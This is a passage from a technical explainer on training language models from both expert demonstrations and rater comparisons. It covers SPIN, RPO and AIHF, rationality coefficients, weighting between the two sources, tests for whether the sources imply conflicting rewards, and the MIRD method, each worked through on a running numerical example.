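If each round fits its data exactly, the new policy is proportional to π_t(y) · (p(y) / π_t(y))^(1/λ), where p(y) is the demonstrators' probability of writing y. At λ = 1, one round matches the demonstrators' probabilities exactly, and a smaller λ makes the policy overshoot them. At λ = 0.25, a response that the policy produced half as often as the demonstrators becomes eight times too likely, before the probabilities are rescaled. Repeated exact fits converge only if λ is above 0.5, though real training stops well short of an exact fit.

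Chen and colleagues ran SPIN on a Mistral model already trained with SFT on UltraChat, using 50,000 of the same prompts. Four rounds raised its average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, with smaller gains in later rounds. More epochs of SFT added less than 1 point. When Zeng and colleagues ran SPIN, the MT-Bench score rose from 5.37 to 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after two. Overshooting could produce such a collapse, but their results don't establish the cause.

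SPIN can't improve on the demonstrators, because training stops only when the policy matches them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling. Adding comparisons can raise it. The combined loss is

−w · log σ(λ log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − λ log(π(y′) / π_ref(y′))) + the DPO loss on the comparisons

where y is a demonstration and y′ is a sample from the current policy. Li and colleagues call this Self-Play AIHF. Zeng and colleagues identify it with a method called SPAC, although in their experiments they list SPAC among the methods that use only comparisons.

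In the running example, this loss leads to the same policy as RPO with the experts' demonstrations. The two demonstration terms are equally strong when λ = 1 and the SFT reference matches the experts, but they generally differ. The self-play form also needs fresh samples, which the SFT term doesn't. Like other automatic labels, it pulls the policy back towards the demonstrators once raters have helped the policy surpass them.

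### Use in released models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO after SFT, adding a likelihood term on the preferred responses with a weight of 0.2. The term was meant to preserve the format needed for generation and to stop the probability of the preferred responses from falling.

Meta also removed formatting tokens from the DPO loss. Including them sometimes made the model repeat the end of a response or stop abruptly. Meta attributes this to the tokens appearing in both the winning and losing responses, so that the loss pushes their probability up and down at the same time.

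*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) used the same kind of loss to train an 8-billion-parameter model that evaluates other models' answers. Each training response consists of a written critique and a judgment. The developers tried weights of 0.5 and 1 for the likelihood term and chose 1. They applied the term only to the preferred responses, to avoid making poor responses more likely. For both models, the term therefore served to regularise DPO rather than to add an independent source of demonstrations.

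Another remedy for poor coverage is to collect comparisons of the policy's current responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared this with using a fixed dataset for DPO. In the first round, new responses raised Llama 3's AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate by 9.5 points, compared with 3.1 for the fixed data. For Zephyr, which had received only SFT, new responses added 5.6 points and fixed data added 12.7. After Zephyr had trained for a round on the fixed data, new responses added 12.5 points and fixed data added 3.0. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs diverse responses and later benefits more from high-quality ones.

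In their October 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues still present RPO as a way to combine demonstrations and preferences, but conclude that getting the most from a language model appears to require reinforcement learning. One experiment they cite used GPT-4 to compare answers from models trained with PPO and DPO. PPO won 42% of the comparisons, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties.

### What is lost without a separate reward model

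Sun and colleagues labelled the new responses with PairRM, a separate preference model. A developer who chooses DPO to avoid training a reward model may therefore need one anyway to keep improving the policy without more human labels.

A developer can also correct a separate reward model before training a policy on it, and reuse it afterwards. With RPO, the implicit reward and the policy come from the same weights, so they share any mistakes.

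A DPO policy's implicit reward can still score new text, but this requires running both the policy and its reference model. ORPO has no reference model, so it doesn't define this reward. Zeng and colleagues tested DPO's implicit reward on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known winners. It averaged 51% accuracy, compared with 71% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons. On difficult chat and safety questions, the two were within a percentage point. The averages imply that the implicit reward was right on about 37% of ordinary chat pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Such a low score suggests a systematic bias, perhaps related to response length, so this result may not be typical of DPO.

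Adding a demonstration term makes the implicit reward harder to interpret. In the running example, the raters prefer B to A 80% of the time, and DPO's implicit reward predicts the same 80%. Reusing the winners as demonstrations raises the prediction to 85%, because the loss then uses each judgment twice. Using the experts' demonstrations instead lowers it to 66%, a compromise between the raters' choices and the experts' responses.

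## Setting the weight between the two sources

The 66% prediction comes from setting w = 1. A different weight would have given a different compromise between the raters and the experts. Developers can adjust the balance through the source weight or the rationality coefficients, but the two have different effects. Several ordinary coding choices also change the balance unintentionally.

### Reward-rational choice

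The framework that Jeon and colleagues call reward-rational choice treats every piece of feedback as a noisy choice c from a set of options:

P(c) = exp(β · R(ψ(c))) / [sum over options c′ of exp(β · R(ψ(c′)))]

The grounding function ψ maps an option to the behaviour whose reward matters. In comparisons and demonstrations, the option is already a behaviour, so ψ changes nothing. When someone watching a robot can press the off switch or do nothing, ψ maps pressing it to a trajectory in which the robot stands still from then on, and maps doing nothing to the trajectory the robot was about to follow. Metz and colleagues describe six kinds of feedback in this form, including ratings and corrections.

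Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person's choices earn, on average, a reward within some margin ε of the best available, and are otherwise as random as possible. A larger ε gives a smaller β.

To combine sources, one multiplies their likelihoods, as DemPref does, with a coefficient β_D for demonstrators and β_C for raters.

### Why equal coefficients are a weighting

Ghosal and colleagues note that earlier work often left β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. Ibarz and colleagues left β out in their Atari experiments.

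The same coefficient β implies different success rates for a rater and a demonstrator if they choose among different numbers of options. Suppose one option has a reward of 1 and all others have 0. With β = 1, a rater who compares the good option with a bad one picks the good one 73% of the time. A demonstrator with the same β and 100 options picks it 2.7% of the time, and would need a β of 5.6 to reach 73%. If both people succeed 73% of the time but a developer leaves both coefficients at 1, the reward gap inferred from the rater's choices is 1, while the gap inferred from the demonstrator's is 5.6.

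Doubling both coefficients halves the fitted rewards and leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the predictions depend on the coefficients only through the ratio of β_D to β_C. Leaving both at 1 assumes that the experts and raters are equally sensitive to reward. In the running example, with a uniform reference and w = 1, this assumption gives B a 58% chance of beating A. If the experts are half as sensitive as the raters, a ratio of 0.5, the chance is 68%.

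### Repeating the data or rescaling the reward

Setting the source weight w on the demonstrations to 2 has the same effect as including every demonstration twice, and setting it to 0.1 makes ten demonstrations count as one. A rationality coefficient instead multiplies the reward inside the likelihood, which changes what each demonstration implies about the reward.

The table shows the joint fit for the ten demonstrations and ten comparisons, with β_C = 1 and R(A) = 0.

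| w | β_D | R(B) | R(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | −1.33 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.16 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.28 | −14.4 |
| 10 | 1 | −0.49 | −1.72 |
| 1 | 10 | −0.05 | −0.17 |

Reducing either the coefficient β_D or the weight w to 0.1 moves B's reward close to 1.39, the value from the comparisons alone. Reducing β_D moves it further because it makes the experts' choices less improbable under the model. With β_D = 0.1 and a gap of 1.28, the model predicts that experts write B in only 53% of their choices between A and B, so the 3 of 9 times they actually wrote B are weak evidence against it. With w = 0.1, the model still predicts 76%, but the mismatch gets a tenth of its usual weight.

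The effect on C is much larger. No comparison involves C, so its score depends on the one expert in ten who wrote it. With β_D = 0.1, the model treats experts as barely responding to reward, so C needs a very low score to fit how rarely they wrote it. A policy trained on this reward with λ = 1 would write C about once in 8 million responses, compared with once in ten under w = 0.1.

Lowering β_D therefore reduces the demonstrations' influence where comparisons are available, but exaggerates the reward differences inferred from demonstrations where they are the only evidence. Limiting the size of the reward prevents the most extreme exaggeration. Raising β_D to 10 has the reverse effect and squeezes all three rewards into a narrow range.

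A coefficient is appropriate when demonstrators pursue the right reward unreliably and there is some evidence of how unreliable they are. A source weight, w, is for demonstrations that are less independent than they look. If ten demonstrations from one person contain about as much information as two from different people, w = 0.2 corrects the double counting. Without a measurement of reliability, w is safer to tune because it can't inflate the rewards the way a coefficient can.

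### Weights that enter unannounced

The number that a developer types in for w is rarely the effective weight. Several other choices multiply it:

- Dataset size matters if the code sums the losses. A sum gives every item the same weight, while averaging within each dataset would make one of Li and colleagues' 208,000 demonstrations count as 0.29 of one of their 61,000 comparisons.
- Batch proportions can replace dataset size. Drawing one demonstration and one comparison per step, as AIHF does, is equivalent to averaging within each dataset. Drawing three comparisons for each demonstration and averaging over the whole batch reduces the demonstrations' relative weight to a third of that.
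- Language-model code often averages the SFT loss over tokens, while the DPO loss normally uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a demonstration of 200 tokens, this turns w = 1 into 0.005.
- The KL weight λ sets the demonstrators' coefficient in AIHF, which is 1/λ. In the policy loss that combines SFT and DPO, λ instead limits how hard a comparison can push on a response's log-probability. Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes the same w up to ten times heavier relative to the comparisons.
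- The form of the demonstration term matters too, since w = 1 gives different rewards with the likelihood and with demonstration contrasts.

Averaging the reward over steps, unlike averaging the loss, changes the rationality coefficient. In LEOPARD's Half Cheetah experiments, demonstrations lasted 1,000 steps and comparison clips lasted 32. If one behaviour earns 0.1 more per step than another, the returns differ by 100 over a demonstration but by only 3.2 over a clip. Dividing each return by its length would make both differences 0.1, which lowers the demonstrators' coefficient relative to the raters' by a factor of 31.

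Brown, Ek and Mullins designed LEOPARD's loss so that batch sizes wouldn't affect the balance between the sources. They divide each source's loss by the number of steps in the batch, then weight it by the number of steps in the full dataset, in both cases counting only trajectories with something ranked below them. For the Half Cheetah mixture, the 4 demonstrations contribute 4,000 steps throughout. The comparisons arrive in eight rounds of 32, so they contribute 1,024 steps at first and 8,192 at the end. The demonstrations therefore start with roughly four times the weight of the comparisons and end with roughly half, although no setting has changed.

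### How the balance shifts during training

The balance also shifts during training, even when the data stay fixed. In AIHF, a comparison's effect on the reward model shrinks as the preferred response's reward rises above the other's, while a demonstration's effect doesn't shrink in this way. At w = 1, a demonstration's gradient with respect to the reward is twice that of a comparison whose two responses have equal rewards, and 56 times that of one whose preferred response leads by 4.

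If the policy learns slowly, the reward model keeps raising the demonstrations' scores, so the number of policy updates per reward update also implicitly affects how much weight the demonstrations get.

In LEOPARD, the balance tends to shift the other way during training, from demonstrations to comparisons. The demonstration loss usually starts much higher than the comparison loss, because full trajectories are longer than clips and each demonstration ranks above many of the agent's attempts. But demonstrations usually look very different from the agent's behaviour, so the reward model quickly learns to separate them. The comparisons are between clips of the agent's behaviour, which are harder to tell apart, and they supply most of the remaining loss.

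Recording the size of each term's gradient during training would reveal either kind of drift, which the final loss would miss because it doesn't show which source shaped the reward.

### The cost of a wrong coefficient

Ghosal and colleagues measured the effect of assuming the wrong coefficient. Their simulated environment was a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner. The reward assigned a value to each colour, and the four values formed a unit vector. They considered 1,000 candidate rewards, few enough to compute the Bayesian belief exactly.

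To estimate the coefficient, they gave a simulated person four known rewards and collected five pieces of feedback on each. They then collected five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward and inferred it three times, using the fitted coefficient, a default of 1, and the true coefficient. They scored each result by regret, which is 0 if the inferred reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward does, and 1 if the behaviour is no better than random.

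When the simulated people were very unreliable, the fitted coefficient gave much lower regret than the default and did about as well as the true value. When they were more reliable than the default implied, the default did little harm to behaviour but made the inferred reward values less accurate. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a low coefficient when no good estimate is available.

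This is partly because a high coefficient makes mistakes look almost impossible. If someone chooses an option whose true reward is 1 below the best, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of at most 0.37 when β = 1, but at most 0.00005 when β = 10. One mistake can then rule out the correct reward. The paper also includes a proposition that if a person never errs, the true reward remains a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever coefficient the robot assumes. The proposition is false in general, and its proof leaves out the sum in the denominator. In the earlier cup example, a perfect demonstrator with weights of 0.9 on speed and 0.44 on clearance takes the direct route. At β = 1, that choice has a probability of 0.45 under the true weights and 0.71 under "speed only".

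*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same asymmetry with a different Bayesian method. In a grid world with only a few demonstrations, the method did best across 30 random seeds when the demonstrator's assumed reliability was lower than its true reliability.

Following the advice to guess low requires care in a joint fit with a neural reward model. Ghosal and colleagues fixed the length of the reward vector, so a low coefficient could only make the robot less certain. When the reward can take any size, a low β_D can produce scores like the −14.4 for C.

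A fitted coefficient can also partly compensate for systematic errors. When simulated demonstrators were both short-sighted and too focused on extreme rewards, regret was 0.37 with the default coefficient, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. But fitting didn't help with demonstrators who were too optimistic about what would happen. When the optimism was strong, no candidate reward explained the behaviour well at any coefficient.

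The coefficient matters even more when a robot chooses which kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, the true coefficients were 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. The default of 1 led the robot to misjudge which source was more informative, so using the correct values to choose questions mattered a great deal. In another simulation, the true values were 1 for demonstrations and 0.5 for comparisons, but the robot assumed 10 for both. It still mostly asked for demonstrations, so the larger problem was that it trusted the answers too much.

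The study with seven people gave similar results. Its slippery controls made demonstrating much harder than comparing. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The researchers inferred each reward using a coefficient fitted to the same person's feedback on the other four. Fitting the coefficient significantly reduced regret when the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when it chose between the two sources (p = 0.0001), but not when it learned from comparisons (p = 0.34). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values may overstate the evidence.

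### When data can reveal the coefficient

One source alone reveals only the product of its coefficient and the reward. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem for players in competitive games. Theorems about what feedback can reveal usually avoid this problem by assuming that the coefficient is known. Lang and colleagues make this assumption for comparisons, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes it for noisy experts.

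Ghosal and colleagues fixed the length of the reward vector, which lets the data determine β because β alone then sets the scale. This works when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. There is no equally natural way to fix the scale of a neural network's reward, but a developer can set one coefficient to 1 and measure the other relative to it.

Data from the two sources determine the ratio of their coefficients if the sources share a reward and cover the same responses. Suppose raters prefer B to A four to one, a log-odds of 1.39, and experts write B twice as often as A, a log-odds of 0.69. The experts' coefficient is then half the raters'. With only two responses, some positive ratio always fits if both sources favour the same response, so the data can't test whether the sources share a reward. A third response adds one check, because the same ratio must also fit the log-odds between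 it and A. In the running example, the two log-odds have opposite signs, so no positive ratio fits both.

If the sources cover different responses, the data can't determine the ratio without assumptions about how the reward generalises. This lack of overlap is common for language models, because raters usually see only the policy's own samples. Having raters compare some demonstrations with policy samples would create overlap.

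Finding each coefficient separately requires behaviour whose reward is already known. Ghosal and colleagues could set the reward by telling people which colours to seek, but they acknowledge that such calibration may be difficult in other settings. Calibration also measures how well people pursue an assigned goal, so it may miss errors they make when they are unsure what they want. For a language model, mathematics problems with checkable answers could provide a known reward, but a person's reliability at mathematics may be a poor predictor of their reliability at judging tone.

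### The AIHF weight ablation

Li and colleagues varied the source weight, w, in the version of AIHF that trains a policy directly on the sum of an SFT loss and a DPO loss. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with three values of w and tested it on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The table also includes their DPO baseline and shows separate results for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

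| Training | Average of all six | TruthfulQA | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.19 | 53.17 | 65.19 |
| w = 0.01 | 63.46 | 57.55 | 64.64 |
| w = 0.001 | 63.80 | 58.73 | 64.82 |
| w = 0.0001 | 64.28 | 60.03 | 65.14 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the improvement over the baseline is robust to the choice of weight. The overall average supports this, since it varies by less than a point as w changes by a factor of 100. But the whole improvement comes from TruthfulQA. DPO has the highest average on the other five benchmarks, though its lead over w = 0.0001 is negligible.

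The trend is also hard to interpret. Scores rise as w falls towards zero, which suggests that the demonstrations should have even less weight. But setting w to zero gives the DPO loss, and the DPO baseline scores lowest. The best weight could be below 0.0001, but it would be surprising if such a small term added more than a point. Random variation between runs or some other difference in the baseline's training seems at least as likely to explain the gap. The results have no error bars, and sampling error on the mathematics benchmark alone is over a point.

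The starting model had already had SFT on the same collection of demonstrations, so the extra term may mainly have kept the policy from drifting. Li and colleagues also use the best of the three results as this method's score in their main comparison, which favours it slightly. The ablation shows that very small weights can work in this setup, but not how much the demonstrations contribute to a reward model, because the method doesn't train one. The value 0.0001 depends on λ and on how the code averages over tokens, so another developer can't simply copy it.

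### Choosing w on held-out data

A developer can choose the weight by checking how well each candidate predicts new data from both sources. None of these papers tests the following procedure as a whole, but it follows from the problems above:

1. Fix the conventions first. Decide whether each loss is a sum or an average over items and tokens, set λ and the batch proportions, and write down the effective weight of one demonstration relative to one comparison.
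2. Hold out some prompts from each source. If a prompt appears in both, hold it out of both. If a few people supplied most of the data, hold out some people as well.
3. Train on each source alone. These two runs show how well a model can predict each held-out set without help from the other source.
4. Train with weights spaced by factors of ten, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and use several random seeds for each. AIHF needs a new policy for every weight, so it may be worth starting with a smaller model and then checking the best few values at full size.
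5. Measure the log-loss on held-out comparisons. First use a separate part of the held-out comparisons to fit one number that multiplies all the rewards, so that a reward with the right order and the wrong scale isn't penalised.
6. Measure the average log-probability that the trained policy gives to held-out demonstrations. A cheaper test is how often demonstrations outscore the policy's responses, but this becomes misleading once the policy is better than the experts.
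7. Discard any weight that does worse than another on both measures. If the policy is supposed to surpass the demonstrators, choose the largest remaining weight whose comparison loss is within one standard error of the best.

The rule in step 7 uses the demonstrations as much as possible without noticeably worsening the predictions of what raters prefer. If the aim is to match the experts, the two losses should swap roles.

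In the running example, suppose the held-out data have the same proportions as the training data. With a uniform reference and λ = 1, the average losses are:

| w | Comparison loss | Demonstration loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Training on comparisons alone also gives a comparison loss of 0.50, so w = 0.1 barely raises that loss. That weight also gives C a score based on evidence instead of an arbitrary one. The held-out comparisons don't measure this benefit, because none of them involve C. Before choosing a weight, a developer should therefore have raters compare some responses that only the demonstrations cover.

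When both sources follow the same reward and data are scarce, a moderate weight can lower both losses compared with training on either source alone, because pooling the data reduces noise. In the running example, however, every increase in w lowers one loss and raises the other. The held-out data can measure that trade-off, but they can't show whether the experts or the raters are right.

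## When demonstrators and raters imply different rewards

In the running example, the experts wrote A three more times than B, and the raters chose B six more times than A. Each demonstration counts as w votes in the joint fit, so the two margins cancel at w = 2. The reward model ranks B first when w is below 2 and A first when w is above 2. Two developers who set w to 1 and 3 will therefore get opposite rankings from the same data, and neither will be able to tell from the fitted reward that the ranking depended on w.

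Tuning the weight can't settle a disagreement like this. A developer first needs to know whether it is larger than chance would produce, and then what caused it.

### Testing whether one reward fits both sources

A likelihood-ratio test compares a fit that gives each source its own reward with a fit that makes them share one. Separate rewards always fit at least as well, so the test measures how much better they fit:

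statistic = 2 × (log-likelihood with separate rewards − log-likelihood with a shared reward)

In the example, C has a probability of 0.1 under both fits, so it cancels. That leaves nine demonstrations and ten comparisons that bear on A and B.

| Fit | B's share among experts | B's share among raters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | 0.33 | 0.80 | −10.73 |
| Shared reward | 0.58 | 0.58 | −12.93 |

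The statistic is 4.4. If both sources reflected the same reward, it would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter in the separate fit. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) gives the number of extra parameters when people choose from different sets of options. Each distinct set contributes its number of options minus one, and the total number of items minus one is subtracted from the sum. The experts chose from three responses and the raters from two, so the count is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. A chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 4.4 about 4% of the time, so p ≈ 0.04.

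Nineteen choices are a small sample, and Fisher's exact test, which needs no approximation, gives p = 0.07, so the evidence for a conflict is suggestive at best. With 100 demonstrations and 100 comparisons in the same proportions, the statistic would be 44 and there would be little doubt that the two conflict.

The test requires independent choices and summed log-likelihoods with w = 1, since any other weight miscounts the evidence. Economists have long used it to decide whether to pool purchase data with survey answers about what people would buy. Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018) checked it on simulated car buyers in *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity*. The test wrongly rejected shared preferences in 11% of runs, close to the intended 10%, when each of 1,000 purchases came from a different set of cars, but in 81% when they all came from the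 same set. The simulated buyers cared about a feature that the model omitted, such as styling, so every purchase from the same set repeated the same error.

Thousands of votes on a few prompts, or many demonstrations from one writer, could cause the same false alarm. Resampling whole people and prompts, rather than single choices, estimates the noise more accurately. The chi-squared approximation also fails for a neural reward model with more weights than data points. A developer can instead run the test on a few measured features of the responses, or compare the held-out losses of shared and separate reward models.

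### A difference in strength or in direction

Experts and raters who share a reward can still choose B at different rates if their rationality coefficients differ. But a positive coefficient scales the reward gap between A and B without changing its sign. As the experts' coefficient β_D falls towards zero, their choices approach an even split, but they still choose the option with the higher reward more often.

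*Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Methods for Valuing Environmental Amenities* (Adamowicz, Louviere and Williams, 1992) found that actual and hypothetical choices implied preferences that differed only in strength, or scale. The researchers asked people in southwestern Alberta which lakes and rivers they had visited and had them choose between hypothetical sites. The two models looked different when fitted separately. With a separate scale for each source, the test for unequal preferences gave a statistic of 0.003, compared with 294.83 for the test for unequal scales. The preference test had only two degrees of freedom, fewer than the number of site features in both models, so it may not have compared all of them.

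In the running example, the best fit with a shared reward and free coefficients sends β_D towards zero. This fit still matches the raters' 80% but predicts that the experts split evenly between A and B, and the statistic falls from 4.4 to 1.0. No positive coefficient reproduces the experts' one-third share, but nine choices are too few to rule out that they were picking between A and B almost at random. With 100 demonstrations and 100 comparisons, the statistic would be about 10, and unreliability would no longer plausibly explain the mismatch. A developer should therefore test for a difference in direction after allowing for a difference in strength.

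### Signs of conflict during training

The likelihood-ratio statistic can also be computed from the training losses. In the example, the average loss is 0.50 for the comparisons and 0.90 for the demonstrations when each is fitted alone. In the joint fit at w = 1, these rise to 0.61 and 1.01. Each source has ten items, so the total loss rises by 2.2, which is half the statistic. If a source's loss levels off well above the value it reaches alone, the two sources may imply different rewards, provided that the joint model is large enough and has trained for long enough.

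Opposing gradients are harder to interpret, because the gradients from the two sources must cancel at the joint solution whether or not the sources conflict. Only their size is informative. In the example, each source's gradient with respect to B's reward has magnitude 2.21. If the sources shared a reward, chance would typically produce magnitudes of about 1.1.

Contradictory labels also limit how low the loss can go. In Brown and colleagues' LEOPARD, they keep it above log 2 no matter how long training continues. Noisy but compatible data usually do this too.

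The most practical sign that demonstrators and raters imply different rewards may be that the ranking of responses changes with the weight w. A developer can train reward models at several values of w and list the prompts on which the top response changes. The prompt in the running example would be on that list for any range of values that includes 2.

A neural network can reach a low training loss even when demonstrators and raters imply different rewards. This can happen when every demonstration contrast pairs human text with model text, while every comparison pairs two model responses. The network can then fit both sources by giving human-sounding text a high score and ranking the model responses as the raters do. The disagreement appears only when a policy learns to imitate the human style.

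### Why the sources disagree

Specialists often write the demonstrations while crowdworkers judge the responses, and the two groups may want different things. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic as having largely let crowdworkers rely on their own intuitions about what is helpful or harmful. Detailed instructions can also create differences if only one group sees them. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had to check whether code contained enough comments. An expert who never saw that instruction might write fewer comments and seem to disagree with the raters about quality.

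Some disagreement is normal even within one group. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators who judged the same 300 pairs of responses agreed almost 80% of the time. Published datasets can understate this disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for example, collected three to five judgments per pair and kept the three that agreed most. This filtering makes raters look more unanimous than they were, so a likelihood-ratio test exaggerates the evidence of a conflict between raters and demonstrators.

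The same person can also write one thing and prefer another. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI's direct answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. A developer who used the platform answers as demonstrations and automatically labelled them as better would have contradicted the annotators in most pairs. The annotators made both judgments on one screen, so one may have influenced the other. They hadn't written the platform answers, so the study shows a gap between what some people write and what others prefer, but doesn't show that gap within one person.

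Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, studied feedback that comes from one person. When a user edits a model's draft, the final text is a demonstration, the user's preference for it over the draft is a comparison, and the amount of editing measures the user's effort. They prove that methods based on each of these signals have different trade-offs, depending on the user and the data. Combining the methods worked better than using any one of them in two test domains. The way a developer interprets an edit can therefore affect the results even when the user's preferences haven't changed.

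People do change their minds, though. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. A single mismatch between what someone writes and what they choose is therefore weak evidence of a conflict between the two. To show a conflict, the mismatches need to lean consistently in one direction.

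People's demonstrations may also fall short of their own standards because they lack skill. The demonstrator in Breakout never tunnelled behind the wall, and a writer may similarly recognise a clear explanation without being able to produce one. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that annotators tended to favour machine text over human text when they couldn't tell which was which. Even on emotional questions, three of four annotators preferred the machine's answers. They generally preferred the human text when they could recognise it, so their judgments seem to reflect beliefs about the author as well as the writing.

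Raters may instead be responding to how a response is written. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants scored annotations by a human and by an AI. The two were about equally accurate, and participants mostly agreed with both. The human did slightly better at identifying ableist language in six of seven surveys, and the AI did better at correcting it in six of seven. Yet when participants had to choose an annotator, 43.9% chose the AI and 23.4% the human, largely because of the AI's style and structure. The early WorldPM checkpoints' preference for longer answers suggests that length can have a similar effect. A confident tone might too, but "style and structure" is too broad a category to show that it does.

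Finally, demonstrators and raters may agree on the reward while the likelihood for one source is wrong, as with the idea that had two equally good wordings. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a wrong likelihood in two grid worlds. They fitted one reward to a single demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 signals to stop, all simulated, and made one source noisier or less well calibrated than the model assumed. With faulty comparisons, ratings or stop signals, the resulting policy kept at least 90% of its normal return. With a faulty demonstration, it kept 38% in one world and 50% in the other, and corrupting all four sources at once did no further harm. One likely reason is that the likelihood treats each action in a demonstration as a separate, confident choice. The averages come from only ten runs, with standard errors of 13 to 17 points, but the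 gap is too large for that to explain.

A model of a demonstrator or rater can fit the data well and still be wrong. Ghosal and colleagues simulated extremely short-sighted demonstrators whose behaviour the standard noise model could reproduce almost perfectly. The model fit about equally well with any of the candidate rewards, so the demonstrations no longer identified the true one.

Several of these causes leave the same trace in the data. Raters who prefer polished model text to expert text may be recognising better answers or falling for better formatting. In the running example, a few extra questions would help to separate the explanations:

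| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Show the experts A and B and ask which is better | Most choose A | The experts and raters want different things |
| Show the experts A and B and ask which is better | Most choose B | The experts write differently from how they judge, or lack the skill to write B |
| Give those experts more time or an outline of B, and have them write again | They now write B | Limited skill |
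| Rewrite A with B's length, layout and tone, and repeat the comparisons | B's lead disappears | The raters were responding to style |
| Group responses that differ only in wording, and refit | The conflict disappears | A wrong model of the demonstrations |

Ten experts would usually be enough for the opening check. Each expert chooses B with probability 0.8 if they judge as the raters do, and with probability one third if their judgments match their own writing. If six or more votes for B count as agreement with the raters, the check would give the wrong answer 3% of the time in the first case and 8% in the second.

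### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Sometimes a developer can't find out why the two sources disagree. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, ask what an agent should believe in that situation. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she almost always eats cake. One method confidently infers from her words that she prefers toast, another infers from her choices that she prefers cake, and at least one of them is wrong. Multiplying the two likelihoods, as a joint objective does, gives every reward a very low likelihood. Rescaling these likelihoods into probabilities can then produce a confident belief in a reward that neither source supports.

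They propose returning to a broader distribution over rewards. They assume an agent that acts now but can learn more about the reward later, and whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. Such an agent needs four things from the distribution:

- It should include every reward whose weight on each feature comes from one of the two sources, because each source may be wrong about different features.
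- It should include the trade-offs in between. If one source implies that Alice wants the fastest flight ($9, one hour) and the other the cheapest ($1, nine hours), it should also include rewards that favour a five-hour flight for $2.
- Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the distribution should lead to it too. Otherwise the agent would be too uncertain to do anything useful.
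- The two sources' behaviours should be about equally likely, so that neither drowns out the other.

Trusting demonstrators and raters wherever they agree makes an agent useful, but leaves it vulnerable to mistakes they share.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviour instead of averaging rewards. It takes a finished reward from each source and draws samples as follows:

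1. Draw a mixing proportion b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, each from a policy trained on one source's reward with probability b, and otherwise from a policy trained on the other's.
3. Fit a single reward to the whole set with maximum causal entropy IRL. This reward is one sample.
4. Repeat with a new b.

In the running example, a policy trained on the demonstration reward writes B a third of the time, and one trained on the comparison reward writes it 80% of the time. With enough simulated responses, each MIRD sample gives B a share of b · 0.33 + (1 − b) · 0.80. In their experiments, Krasheninnikov and colleagues drew b from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. With that distribution, B's average share is 57%, almost the same as in the joint fit. But 59% of the samples rank B first and 41% rank A first, whereas the joint fit only ranks B slightly higher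 than A.

They prove that a policy trained on any sampled reward has average features between those of the two original policies, so it earns at least as much true reward as the worse of the two. Adding the rewards together doesn't guarantee this. In their counterexample, the two rewards lead to different states that share a third feature, but maximising the sum leads to another state that lacks it. If the true reward values that feature, maximising the sum can be worse than following either source.

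MIRD meets the requirements about agreement and balance but not the other two. A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates trajectories from every combination of the sources' feature weights. It covers the extra rewards and trade-offs that MIRD misses, but the sources' agreement on one feature no longer determines how the agent behaves on that feature. It also scales badly, since ten disputed features have 1,024 combinations.

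Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested both methods and five simpler ones in a small grid world. The agent can irreversibly turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. A planner chooses the agent's actions and penalizes those that would leave it unable to satisfy rewards in the distribution.

In one test, the first source gave cake a reward of 3, the second gave toast 3, and both gave pasta 1. MIRD made dough and stopped, which kept cake and toast available. MIRD-IF left the flour unused to keep pasta available too, because both strong preferences could be wrong and pasta could be best. Both choices are defensible. When the two rewards were simply added, the agent committed to cake or toast.

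In another test, both sources gave cake a positive reward, about 0.1 in one and 1 in the other. The agent made the cake under every method except one, which treated each reward as the true reward plus Gaussian noise. That method's distribution gave a 22% chance that cake was harmful, so the agent did not make it.

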